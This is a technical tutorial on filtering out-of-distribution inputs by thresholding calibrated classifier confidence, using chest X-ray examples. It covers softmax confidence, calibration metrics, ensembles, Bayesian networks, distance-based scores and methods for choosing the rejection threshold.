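# Filtering Out-of-Distribution Inputs with a Threshold on Calibrated Confidence

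## The rule, the problem it addresses and the terms needed

A neural network classifier assigns every input to one of a fixed list of classes, even an input that belongs to none of them. Confidence thresholding is one of the simplest ways to limit the resulting errors. The network outputs a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer, and the surrounding system uses the answer only when that number is high enough. Researchers hope that confidence drops on inputs unlike the training data, so that a single cut-off filters them out. They have tried this with single networks, with ensembles (several networks whose predictions they average) and with Bayesian neural networks, which average over many plausible settings of one network's weights.

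Chest X-rays illustrate the problem. In *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Berger, Paschali and colleagues (2021) trained a network to distinguish cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) from pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall). They then gave it X-rays of patients who had a fracture but neither of these conditions. Both answers available to the network are wrong for these X-rays, which should ideally go to a radiologist.

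This could easily happen in a hospital, because datasets label only a limited number of common diseases. Shi, Malhi and colleagues (2021) note in *CheXseen* that pneumomediastinum, a serious condition, appears in none of the commonly used chest X-ray databases. They trained models on three diseases plus a "no disease" label, then tested them on six other diseases, which the models tended to label "no disease". The error arises because standard training relies on the assumption that every input the model meets will come from the same distribution as the training data. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) call this the closed-set assumption in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

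### From logits to a decision

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. Logits can take any value, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. With K classes and logits z₁ to z_K, the probability of class k is

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

and the confidence is the largest of the pₖ. Many papers call it the maximum softmax probability.

Suppose the model gives a film a logit of 2.0 for cardiomegaly and 0.5 for pneumothorax. The exponentials are 7.39 and 1.65, which add up to 9.04, so the probabilities are 0.82 and 0.18, and the confidence is the larger, 0.82. Suppose the model gives a fracture film logits of 1.1 and 0.7 for the same two classes. The same calculation gives a confidence of 0.60.

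The rule also needs a threshold, τ. If the confidence is at least τ, the system answers with the most probable class; otherwise it rejects the input or passes it to a person. With τ at 0.75, the system answers "cardiomegaly" for the first film and passes the fracture to the radiologist. The rule has hardly changed over the years, and Valdenegro-Toro (2026) teaches it in this form in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. People also use the rule when unfamiliar inputs aren't a concern, to let a classifier abstain on hard cases. In this use, called selective classification, they judge the classifier by its accuracy on the inputs it answers.

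Softmax probabilities must add up to 1 over the listed classes, so softmax cannot assign any probability to "none of these", and the confidence can never fall below 1/K, which is 0.5 here. The confidence also depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 12.0 and 10.5 give 0.82, just as 2.0 and 0.5 do, so the confidence does not show whether the evidence for both classes was strong or weak.

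### Kinds of unfamiliar input

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of distribution shift. Under semantic shift, a new category appears, such as a bicycle when the training labels included no bicycles. Under covariate shift, the categories stay the same but their appearance changes, such as when a system trained on daytime images is used at night.

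Rejecting an input is always correct under semantic shift, because every answer the model could give is wrong. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) concludes that the model should make no prediction in this case. Under covariate shift a right answer exists, so a filter that rejects the input may discard a correct prediction.

Researchers disagree on whether covariate-shifted inputs count as OOD. In *COOkeD*, Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025) count them as ID because the classifier should be able to handle them. Valdenegro-Toro defines OOD more broadly and, for a model trained on certain dog breeds, includes the missing breeds. Rejecting a blurred X-ray is therefore an error under the first convention and correct under the second, so anyone comparing results across papers has to check which convention each paper uses.

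OOD inputs also differ in how far they lie from the training data. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues use a definition in which near OOD data differ from the training data only in their classes, while far OOD data also differ in general appearance. The fracture films are near OOD because they come from the same kind of machine and show the same part of the body. *A knee cannot have lung disease* (2022) tested far OOD inputs by giving a chest X-ray classifier radiographs of other body parts and everyday photographs. Near OOD inputs are usually harder to detect.

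### Calibration

Calibration concerns whether a confidence of 0.82 can be read as an 82% chance that the answer is right. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, among all predictions with confidence p, a share p is correct. For example, we expect 80 out of 100 predictions at 0.8 to be right. Calibration is a property of a large set of predictions, so nobody can check it on a single film.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

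ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m and n is the total. The following figures, invented for illustration, describe a two-class network on 1,000 ID films.

| Confidence bin | Films | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.0020 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 100 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.0050 |
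| 0.7–0.8 | 150 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.0135 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 250 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.0250 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 400 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.0320 |

The last column adds up to 0.0775, an ECE of 7.75%. Confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, so this network is overconfident throughout.

*V-ECE* (2026) reports that the binned estimate of expected calibration error (ECE) is biased, tends to overstate the true error, and depends on the number of bins. Pavlovic (2025) notes in *Understanding Model Calibration* that ECE is still widely used, and asks whether it is good enough for most purposes. As Valdenegro-Toro notes, a network that outputs the same confidence for every input, equal to its overall accuracy, has an ECE of zero. That confidence is useless for filtering, because no threshold could separate the inputs.

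Overconfidence like that in the table is common. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) measured ECE on image and text classifiers and found values mostly between 4% and 10%. A small five-layer network of 1990s design had an average confidence close to its accuracy, whereas a 110-layer network was more accurate but much too confident. They suggest that this is due to the training loss, which penalises low probability on the correct class. A network that already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can still reduce the loss by raising its confidence, and larger networks have more capacity to do so. They note that they cannot claim causality.

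The remedy they recommended is temperature scaling. One divides all the logits by a single positive constant T before applying softmax:

confidence = maxₖ exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and as T grows the confidence approaches 1/K. The largest logit stays the largest, so the answers and the accuracy do not change. To find T, one keeps the network fixed and minimises the same loss on held-out ID data. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, this one constant reduced the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%.

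In the running example, T = 2 lowers the cardiomegaly film from 0.82 to 0.68 and the fracture from 0.60 to 0.55. With τ still at 0.75, both now go to the radiologist. The right threshold therefore depends on the temperature, and anyone who recalibrates a network has to set τ again.

### Measuring a filter

Most papers measure how well confidence separates ID from OOD inputs by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random ID input has higher confidence than a random OOD input. If three ID films have confidences of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60 and two OOD films have 0.70 and 0.55, the ID film has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 means confidence separates them no better than chance, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

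That calculation uses only the order of the scores, so methods can be compared without choosing a threshold. A deployed filter needs one, because films arrive one at a time, with no labelled OOD set to rank them against, and the system has to accept or reject each film by comparing its score with a fixed number.

FPR95 comes closer to that situation. It is the share of OOD inputs that the filter accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. The 5% of ID inputs that the filter rejects are false alarms. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) warns that papers differ on whether ID or OOD is the "positive" class, so two papers can report different quantities as FPR95.

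They also show that a filter can have an AUROC many readers would call good and still accept about half of the out-of-distribution inputs. They took a network trained on CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100, and scored inputs with ODIN, a variant of the confidence score that adds a temperature and a small perturbation of the input. The AUROC was 0.991 against the varied photographs of Tiny ImageNet and 0.899 against SVHN, a set of house-number images. At a single threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the filter accepted 4.3% of the Tiny ImageNet photographs and 50.9% of the SVHN images.

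Berger and colleagues had a related problem with chest X-rays. The ODIN perturbation alone pushed all the confidences very high. The AUROC was just as good as with a temperature that spread them out again, because tiny differences are enough to rank the inputs. But a workable threshold is much easier to choose when the confidences are spread out.

### Where the rule came from

The use of softmax confidence as a standard test for OOD inputs goes back to *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). Hendrycks and Gimpel asked whether confidence could reveal that a classifier had made a mistake or that an input came from outside the training distribution. They trained ordinary networks on images, text and speech, recorded the maximum softmax probability on each test input, and computed the AUROC.

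For mistakes on ID inputs, it reached 0.97 on MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100. For OOD inputs, they gave each network data from another source. The table below shows some of their results, with the average confidence on the OOD inputs in the last column.

| Training data | OOD inputs | AUROC | Average confidence on OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 0.95 | 0.72 |
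| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| MNIST | Letters in printed typefaces | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Film reviews | Product reviews | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| 15 newsgroups | 5 other newsgroups | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| *Wall Street Journal* text | Tweets | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| *Wall Street Journal* text | Weblogs | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| English speech | Chinese speech | 0.85 | 0.64 |

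Hendrycks and Gimpel's main warning was that the raw softmax probability misleads when read alone but is useful in comparison with the probabilities that ID inputs receive. A digit classifier given pure random noise has an average confidence of 91%, which is absurd as a probability of being right. They attributed this to the exponential in softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities, so an even spread over the classes is rare. Yet the AUROC on the same noise is 0.90, because real digits usually score higher still. Even the comparison helped little with the weblog texts, where the AUROC was not far above chance. They described these texts as unusually close to the training data.

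They offered the method as a baseline and improved on it in the same paper. Adding a component that learned to distinguish clean inputs from distorted ones, using a reconstruction of the input, raised the average AUROC on a set of MNIST tests from 0.93 to 1.00. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues still described plain confidence as a widely used baseline in 2025, and newer systems have also been found to produce poor probabilities that still give useful rankings. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024) reports this for chat language models answering multiple-choice questions, where a threshold chosen on 20 labelled examples did substantially better than never abstaining.

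If raw confidence is a poor estimate of the probability that an answer is right, a natural fix is to calibrate it before applying the threshold. With good calibration, answers at a confidence of 0.9 or more are right at least about 90% of the time, so a hospital could choose τ from the error rate it is willing to accept. Guo and colleagues had this kind of use in mind when they wrote that a diagnostic network should hand over to doctors when its confidence is low. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) argues that calibration and OOD detection are both motivated by the idea that confidence should be low when the distribution shifts.

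This reasoning is weakest where it moves from familiar films to unfamiliar ones. Guo and colleagues assume that the training, validation and test data all come from one distribution, so a low ECE on cardiomegaly and pneumothorax films shows calibration only for those two conditions. The two-class network is always wrong on fractures, so a calibrated confidence would be 0, which softmax cannot produce. The filter can still work if fractures score lower than most of the familiar films, but experiments are needed to test whether calibration helps achieve this.

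## How single, ensemble and Bayesian networks produce a score

Filtering with a threshold requires one score per input. Confidence is one option, and a single network's logits give several others. Ensembles and Bayesian networks make many predictions for the same input, so the disagreement among them can also serve as a score.

### Four scores from one network

An ordinary network has fixed weights and turns an input into logits in one computation, the forward pass. The four scores below summarize those logits in different ways and require no retraining.

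Confidence uses only the largest class probability. Entropy uses all of them:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

With natural logarithms, entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and log K when the K classes share it equally. High entropy therefore corresponds to low confidence, and the filter rejects inputs above the threshold instead of below it. With two classes, entropy and confidence always rank inputs identically, because each determines the other. With three, the rankings can differ, since the probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) both have a confidence of 0.5 but have entropies of 0.69 and 1.04. The difference may be small in practice. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tested a score closely related to entropy, the divergence of the softmax output from a uniform distribution, and its AUROCs were highly correlated with those of confidence.

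Entropy, like confidence, depends only on the differences between logits. In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) proposed using the largest logit, before any softmax, as the score. They designed it for classifiers with hundreds or thousands of classes, many of which look alike. Such a classifier may split its probability between two similar classes, which lowers confidence even though the image is familiar. Suppose a familiar image gets logits of 10, 10 and 2, and an unfamiliar one gets 1, 1 and −7. The differences are the same, so both have a confidence of 0.50, but their maximum logits are 10 and 1. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes overlap little, maximum logit and confidence performed almost equally. The maximum logit also suits classifiers that can give one image several labels, which have no softmax.

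The energy score combines all the logits without normalising them. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it as

E(x) = −T log Σₖ exp(zₖ/T)

where T is a temperature, usually 1. Negative energy is then the logarithm of the softmax denominator. Higher energy suggests an OOD input, so the filter accepts an input when −E(x) exceeds the threshold. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the same direction. Valdenegro-Toro's lecture notes give the reverse, which is correct only for negative energy.

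For the two films from the running example, the four scores are as follows.

| Score | Cardiomegaly film (logits 2.0, 0.5) | Fracture film (logits 1.1, 0.7) | Reject when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.82 | 0.60 | low |
| Entropy | 0.475 | 0.674 | high |
| Maximum logit | 2.0 | 1.1 | low |
| Negative energy | 2.20 | 1.61 | low |

A short identity connects three of them when T is 1:

log(confidence) = maxₖ zₖ + E(x)

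For the cardiomegaly film, this is 2.0 − 2.20 = −0.20, the logarithm of 0.82. Liu and colleagues use the identity to explain why confidence can fail. Familiar inputs tend to have a higher maximum logit and a lower energy, so adding the two cancels part of the signal in each. In their example, a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave one CIFAR-10 image a confidence of 1.0 and one house-number image a confidence of 0.99, which leaves almost no room for a threshold between them. The negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11, respectively.

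For K classes, negative energy is never less than the maximum logit and exceeds it by at most log K, which is 0.69 for two classes and 6.9 for a thousand, so the two scores often agree.

The ordinary training loss does not fix the level of the energy, because adding the same constant to every logit of an input changes its energy but not its probabilities or its loss. The score therefore relies on a tendency of trained networks to give ID inputs lower energy. Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary training produces this tendency because it raises the logit of the correct class, which dominates the sum. They also offer a version that does fix the level, by fine-tuning the network with an extra penalty whenever an ID image's energy rises above one margin or an outlier's energy falls below another. Unlike the plain score, this version requires outlier images for training.

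### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same architecture. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, set out the recipe:

1. Give M networks different random starting weights. The recommended default is M = 5.
2. Train each network on the whole training set, shuffled in its own random order, independently of the others.
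3. Run a new input through all M networks and apply softmax to each set of logits.
4. Average the M probabilities for each class. The largest average is the ensemble's confidence.

In symbols, with pₖ⁽ᵐ⁾ for the probability that member m assigns to class k, the averaged prediction is

p̄ₖ = (1/M) Σₘ pₖ⁽ᵐ⁾

The random starts matter because many different settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well, and each training run ends at a different one. Older ensemble methods often create variety by giving each member a random resample of the data, but Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made results worse. A typical resample contains only about 63% of the distinct training examples, and deep networks generally do better with more data. Their method can also train each member on slightly perturbed copies of its inputs to make the predictions smoother.

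Suppose three ensemble members give a fracture film probabilities of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.10 for cardiomegaly. Their confidences are 0.95, 0.60 and 0.90, because the third member gives pneumothorax a probability of 0.90. The average probability of cardiomegaly is 0.55, which is the ensemble's confidence. An ensemble's confidence never exceeds the average confidence of its members, and it is lower whenever their most probable classes differ.

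An ensemble might filter better than one network if its members' predictions agree on familiar films and differ on unfamiliar ones, because averaging would then lower confidence mainly on the unfamiliar films. But the predictions can also agree on an unfamiliar film. If all three members assign 0.95 to cardiomegaly for the fracture film, the ensemble's average is also 0.95.

Some ensembles save computation by sharing weights between members. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) describe two such variants in *probly*, a software package and benchmark for uncertainty methods. A subensemble trains one network body with several output layers. BatchEnsemble keeps one shared weight matrix per layer and rescales it slightly differently for each member. Because the members have so much in common, they tend to disagree less.

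### Bayesian networks

Bayesian networks also average predictions, but they derive the average from probability theory. One starts with a prior p(θ), a distribution over the weights θ before training. Bayes' rule combines it with the training data D to give the posterior p(θ | D), which is high for weights that are plausible under the prior and fit the data well. The prediction for an input x averages over all possible weights:

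p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

This is the posterior predictive distribution. If the weights had only three possible settings, with posterior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and those settings gave a film cardiomegaly probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the integral would reduce to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.77. The filter then thresholds the largest class probability, as before.

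A real network has millions of weights, and nobody can compute the posterior or the integral exactly. Practical methods replace the posterior with something easier to sample from, draw M sets of weights θ₁ to θ_M, and average:

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/M) Σₘ p(y | x, θₘ)

Bayesian averaging has the same form as the ensemble average, and researchers often interpret deep ensembles as rough samples from a posterior. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues note that Bayesian averaging assumes one setting of the weights is the true one and spreads probability because the data have not yet identified it, while an ensemble combines models without that assumption. They add that even exact Bayesian averaging would have no guarantee under distribution shift. Its quality also depends on the prior, which people often choose for convenience.

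**Monte Carlo dropout** is the easiest approximation to apply. Dropout is a training technique that sets each activation in a layer to zero with some probability at each training step, so that the network does not rely on particular units. It is normally switched off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on, running the same input through the network many times and averaging the results. Each pass zeroes a different random set of activations and so behaves like a different network. Hofman and colleagues use 100 passes and a dropout probability of 0.5. A variant called DropConnect zeroes individual weights instead of activations.

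This may not approximate a posterior. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues point out that a posterior has to depend on the training data, but people often fix the dropout rate without using that data. In that case, they find it more plausible to view the method as an ensemble whose members share weights.

**Variational inference** approximates the posterior directly. One picks a simple family of distributions q(θ), commonly an independent Gaussian for every weight, and searches for the member of the family closest to the posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Expanding it with Bayes' rule gives

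KL(q ‖ posterior) = KL(q ‖ prior) − E_q[log p(D | θ)] + log p(D)

Nobody can compute the last term, but it does not depend on q, so we can drop it and minimise the rest. The first remaining term keeps q near the prior, and the second is the usual training loss averaged over weights drawn from q. Bayes by Backprop minimises their sum with ordinary gradient descent. It stores a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each weight, which doubles the number of parameters. At each step it draws each weight as μ + σε, with ε drawn from a standard Gaussian.

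The extra randomness makes the loss noisy. Valdenegro-Toro warns that training can take several times as many epochs (passes through the training data) and that large models often fail to converge. A refinement called Flipout reduces the noise by giving each example in a batch its own random perturbation of the weights. Hofman and colleagues needed a different starting point for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, so they centred the prior on the weights of an already trained network and allowed only small deviations. Their samples therefore stay close to one known solution, whereas independent ensemble runs can end far apart.

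**The last-layer Laplace approximation** starts from a network that someone has trained in the usual way. It keeps every layer fixed except the last, which turns a vector of features φ(x) into logits, and it puts a Gaussian around the trained weights of that layer:

p(W | D) ≈ N(Ŵ, H⁻¹)

Here Ŵ is the trained weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at Ŵ, including the term for the prior. The Gaussian is narrow where the loss curves steeply, because a small change in the weights would fit the data much worse, and wide where the loss is flat, because the data leave the weights uncertain.

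Uncertain weights make the logits uncertain. With two classes, the difference between the logits has a mean m, equal to the original network's value, and a variance v that grows when φ(x) points in a direction the training data say little about. A standard approximation for the averaged probability of the favoured class is

confidence ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−m / √(1 + πv/8)))

For the cardiomegaly film, m is 1.5. With v = 0 the confidence is 0.82, the same as the single network's, and with v = 10 it falls to 0.66, though the answer stays the same. But the correction depends on the features, so if the fixed layers give a fracture film the same features as a typical cardiomegaly film, v is small and the confidence stays high.

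A similar method, the variational Bayesian last layer, learns its Gaussian during training instead of fitting it afterwards. Both methods need only one pass through the earlier layers because the repeated sampling happens at the final layer.

### Ambiguity and disagreement

Averaging produces a single set of probabilities and hides how the members arrived at it. A standard formula recovers part of the lost information by splitting the entropy of the averaged prediction:

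H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(p⁽ᵐ⁾) + I

The first term on the right is the average entropy of the members' predictions, which is high when each member spreads its probability over several classes. The second term, I, is the mutual information between the prediction and the choice of member, and it equals the average KL divergence of the members' predictions from their mean. Because it is high when those predictions differ widely, researchers use it to measure epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty about which model is right. The same formula applies to a Bayesian network, with each set of sampled weights treated as a member.

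Three cases with two members show the difference.

| Member 1 | Member 2 | Confidence of the average | Entropy of the average | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.99) | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

In the first case, both members assign equal probability to the two classes, as they might for a familiar kind of film that shows signs of both conditions. In the second, each assigns almost all its probability to a different class, which suggests that the training data did not determine how to classify such a film. The averaged prediction is (0.5, 0.5) in both cases, so a threshold on confidence or total entropy cannot distinguish them, but mutual information separates them completely.

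Ideally for filtering, unfamiliar films would resemble the second case. If they resemble the first, a threshold on confidence rejects them but a threshold on mutual information accepts them. If they resemble the third, both thresholds accept them. A single network has only one member, so its mutual information is always zero.

Hofman and colleagues also tested a way to split confidence. The shortfall of the ensemble's confidence from 1 equals the average shortfall of its members plus a disagreement term. This term is the average difference between each member's highest probability and the probability it assigns to the ensemble's predicted class, so it is zero whenever all members have the same top class. For example, two members with probabilities (0.99, 0.01) and (0.55, 0.45) differ a good deal and have a mutual information of 0.167, but their disagreement term is 0. Hofman and colleagues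 report that members share a top class for most inputs, both ID and OOD, which makes this term a poor detector. They conclude that a benchmark should state its uncertainty measure as explicitly as its method. They also note that other researchers have shown that the entropy split violates several properties expected of a principled measure.

### Single networks that measure distance

Other methods try to detect unfamiliar inputs with a single network by measuring how far an input lies from the training data. They measure this distance between feature vectors inside the network because the distance between raw images is not very informative. For example, shifting an X-ray sideways changes almost every pixel.

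Ordinary training can make such distances unreliable. Because training only has to separate the known classes, the network may give a fracture almost the same features as a cardiomegaly film, a problem called feature collapse. To counter this, researchers constrain the network so that distances between features roughly follow distances between inputs. Spectral normalisation, which divides a layer's weights by the largest factor by which they can stretch a vector, limits how fast the features can change as the input changes. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, help keep different inputs distinct.

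**Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ)** replaces softmax with distances to one centre per class. For class c it computes

K_c = exp(−d_c² / 2σ²)

where d_c² is the average squared difference between the input's features, after a learned transformation for that class, and the centre, and σ sets the scale. The answer is the class with the largest K_c, and that value is also the score. With σ = 0.1, the value Hofman and colleagues use, an input with d² = 0.002 scores 0.90 and one with d² = 0.06 scores 0.05. The K_c need not add up to 1, so all of them can be close to zero, which softmax does not allow. Against feature collapse, DUQ adds a penalty on the gradient of its outputs with respect to the input.

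**The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP)** replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples. This gives a Gaussian over the logits, as in the Laplace approximation. Averaging the softmax outputs of samples from this Gaussian gives the class probabilities. These become more even as the distance increases, so the confidence falls.

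**Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU)** keeps the softmax and adds a separate score. After training the network with spectral normalisation, DDU runs the training set through it once more and fits a Gaussian to each class, using the mean and covariance of that class's feature vectors. The score for a new input is the density of its feature vector under the weighted sum of these Gaussians. A low density means the input is unfamiliar. If the density is high, the softmax entropy shows whether the input is ambiguous between known classes.

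A density behaves differently from a class probability. Suppose the features reduce to one number z, and the two equally common classes are Gaussians with variance 1 and means −2 and +2. The table compares the density of z with the confidence of a softmax that fits these classes perfectly.

| Position z | Confidence | Density |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (centre of a class) | 0.9997 | 0.20 |
| 0 (midway between the classes) | 0.50 | 0.054 |
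| 8 (far beyond one class) | above 0.9999 | 0.000000003 |

The input at 8 resembles nothing in the training data, and its density is practically zero. Yet it has the highest confidence in the table, because it lies much further from one class than from the other. A confidence threshold would reject the input at 0 first, although that input is far less unusual.

DUQ's score is a distance and DDU's is a density, and neither is the probability that the answer is right. Temperature scaling does not affect DDU's density because it changes only the logits. The density is reliable only if the features separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. A fracture whose features fall in the middle of the cardiomegaly cluster gets a high density and so looks familiar.

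### What each method costs

| Method | Training runs | Forward passes per input |
|---|---|---|
| Single network with confidence, entropy, maximum logit or energy | 1 | 1 |
| DUQ | 1, with a gradient penalty | 1 |
| SNGP | 1 | 1, plus samples at the last layer |
| DDU | 1, plus one pass over the training set | 1 |
| Deep ensemble | M, often 5 or 10 | M |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | M, for example 100 |
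| Variational inference | 1, with about twice the parameters | M, for example 100 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 1, plus fitting the Gaussian | 1, plus samples at the last layer |

Hofman and colleagues report that, on CIFAR-10, a single model took about 30 minutes to train on one graphics processor and an ensemble-based model about 5 hours. On ImageNet, where they fine-tuned pretrained networks, the times were roughly 3 and 25 hours. Once trained, ensembles of ten need ten passes per input, compared with 100 for their Monte Carlo dropout and variational networks, so a method that takes less computation to train can take more to run. Ensemble members can also train and run in parallel, which shortens the wait but requires more hardware.

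## How the threshold is set

Developers must choose the threshold τ, and they can base it on how harmful errors and rejections are, the accuracy the answers must reach, the scores of familiar inputs, or examples of inputs the filter should reject. These methods can give very different thresholds for the same network.

### From the cost of an error

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and passing a film to the radiologist costs c. If the network's answer is right with probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average and rejecting costs c. Answering is cheaper when 1 − p < c, which means

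p > 1 − c

This is Chow's rule, published in 1970. If a rejection is a tenth as bad as an error, c is 0.1 and τ is 0.9. If it is a fifth as bad, c is 0.2 and τ is 0.8, so the cardiomegaly film with a confidence of 0.82 gets an answer when τ is 0.8 but not when it is 0.9. Confidence never falls below 1/K, so with two classes the rule rejects nothing once a rejection is more than half as bad as an error.

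The cost can also vary between inputs, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes it as c(x). The rule does not require an exact probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when c = 0.2, knowing that p exceeds 0.8 is enough to make the decision, so it makes no difference whether p is above 0.88 or above 0.96.

But the rule makes the right choice for an input only if p is on the correct side of the threshold. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow assumed complete knowledge of the class probabilities, which people usually lack in real problems. For example, the overconfident network in the earlier calibration table had an accuracy of only 0.76 on its 250 films with confidence between 0.8 and 0.9. With c = 0.2, the network answers all of them under the rule, at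 an average cost of 0.24, although rejecting them would cost 0.20 each.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds would help if the network were overconfident about pneumothorax but not about cardiomegaly.

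Separate thresholds and better calibration on familiar films don't solve the problem for fractures, because their true p is 0 whatever their confidence. Fractures also make the confidence of other films misleading. Suppose familiar films with a confidence of 0.92 are classified correctly 92% of the time, but 5% of all films with this confidence are fractures. The chance that an answer at this confidence is right is then 0.95 × 0.92 = 0.874, below the 0.9 that c = 0.1 requires.

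### From the accuracy of the answers

A hospital may find it easier to state a required accuracy than a cost. It can then compute the accuracy of the answers on labelled films at each threshold and pick the lowest τ that meets the requirement. The same 1,000 invented films give the following curve.

| τ | Films answered | Correct answers | Accuracy of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 758 | 75.8% |
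| 0.6 | 900 | 705 | 78.3% |
| 0.7 | 800 | 645 | 80.6% |
| 0.8 | 650 | 546 | 84.0% |
| 0.9 | 400 | 356 | 89.0% |

If the hospital requires 84% accuracy, it sets τ to 0.8, and the network answers 65% of the films. The network's overconfidence does no harm here because the hospital measures accuracy from the labels, not the confidence.

The requirement applies only to the average. At τ = 0.8, the accepted films include the 250 with an accuracy of 76%, because higher accuracy on the 400 films with the highest confidence keeps the average high enough. Chow's rule with c = 0.2 and correct probabilities would reject those 250. The curve therefore suits a hospital that has to keep its overall error rate under a limit, while Chow's rule suits one that wants each answer to be worth giving.

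The curve also has sampling error. An accuracy of 356 out of 400 has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be from 86% to 92%. Searching for the lowest τ that meets the target makes this worse, since it favours thresholds that did well by luck. A second labelled set can be used to check the chosen τ.

A curve drawn from familiar films alone does not account for fracture films. Adding 50 fracture films with a confidence of at least 0.9 to the 400 familiar ones lowers the accuracy at τ = 0.9 from 89.0% to 79.1% (356/450). One can include unfamiliar inputs in the curve and count every answer to them as wrong, as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues did to compare ensembles with single networks. The curve then depends on the number and kind of unfamiliar inputs, so the resulting τ is right only if the hospital later receives a similar mix.

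### From the scores of familiar inputs

The most common procedure in OOD research sets τ so that 95% of held-out in-distribution inputs pass, which is also the threshold used to compute FPR95. It requires neither class labels nor a judgment of how harmful each kind of error is.

For the 1,000 invented films, τ is about the 50th lowest confidence, which is near 0.55. The fracture film has a confidence of 0.60, so it passes. The filter also raises accuracy only slightly, from 75.8% to roughly 77%. A threshold of 0.8 would have stopped the fracture film, but it would also have rejected 350 of the 1,000 familiar films.

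The procedure uses only the order of the scores, so it works equally well for energy, mutual information or a density. Any rescaling that preserves the order changes τ but not which films are rejected.

It also gives a single threshold for every kind of unfamiliar input, which a deployed system needs. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues criticise benchmarks for treating each OOD dataset as its own classification task, which lets the threshold change from one dataset to the next. The threshold changes in this way when a similarly named metric is computed as in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (Novello, Dalmau and Andeol, 2024), which counts OOD inputs as the positive class and sets the threshold where the filter catches 95% of them. That threshold differs between house numbers and photographs of scenes, and computing it requires examples of each.

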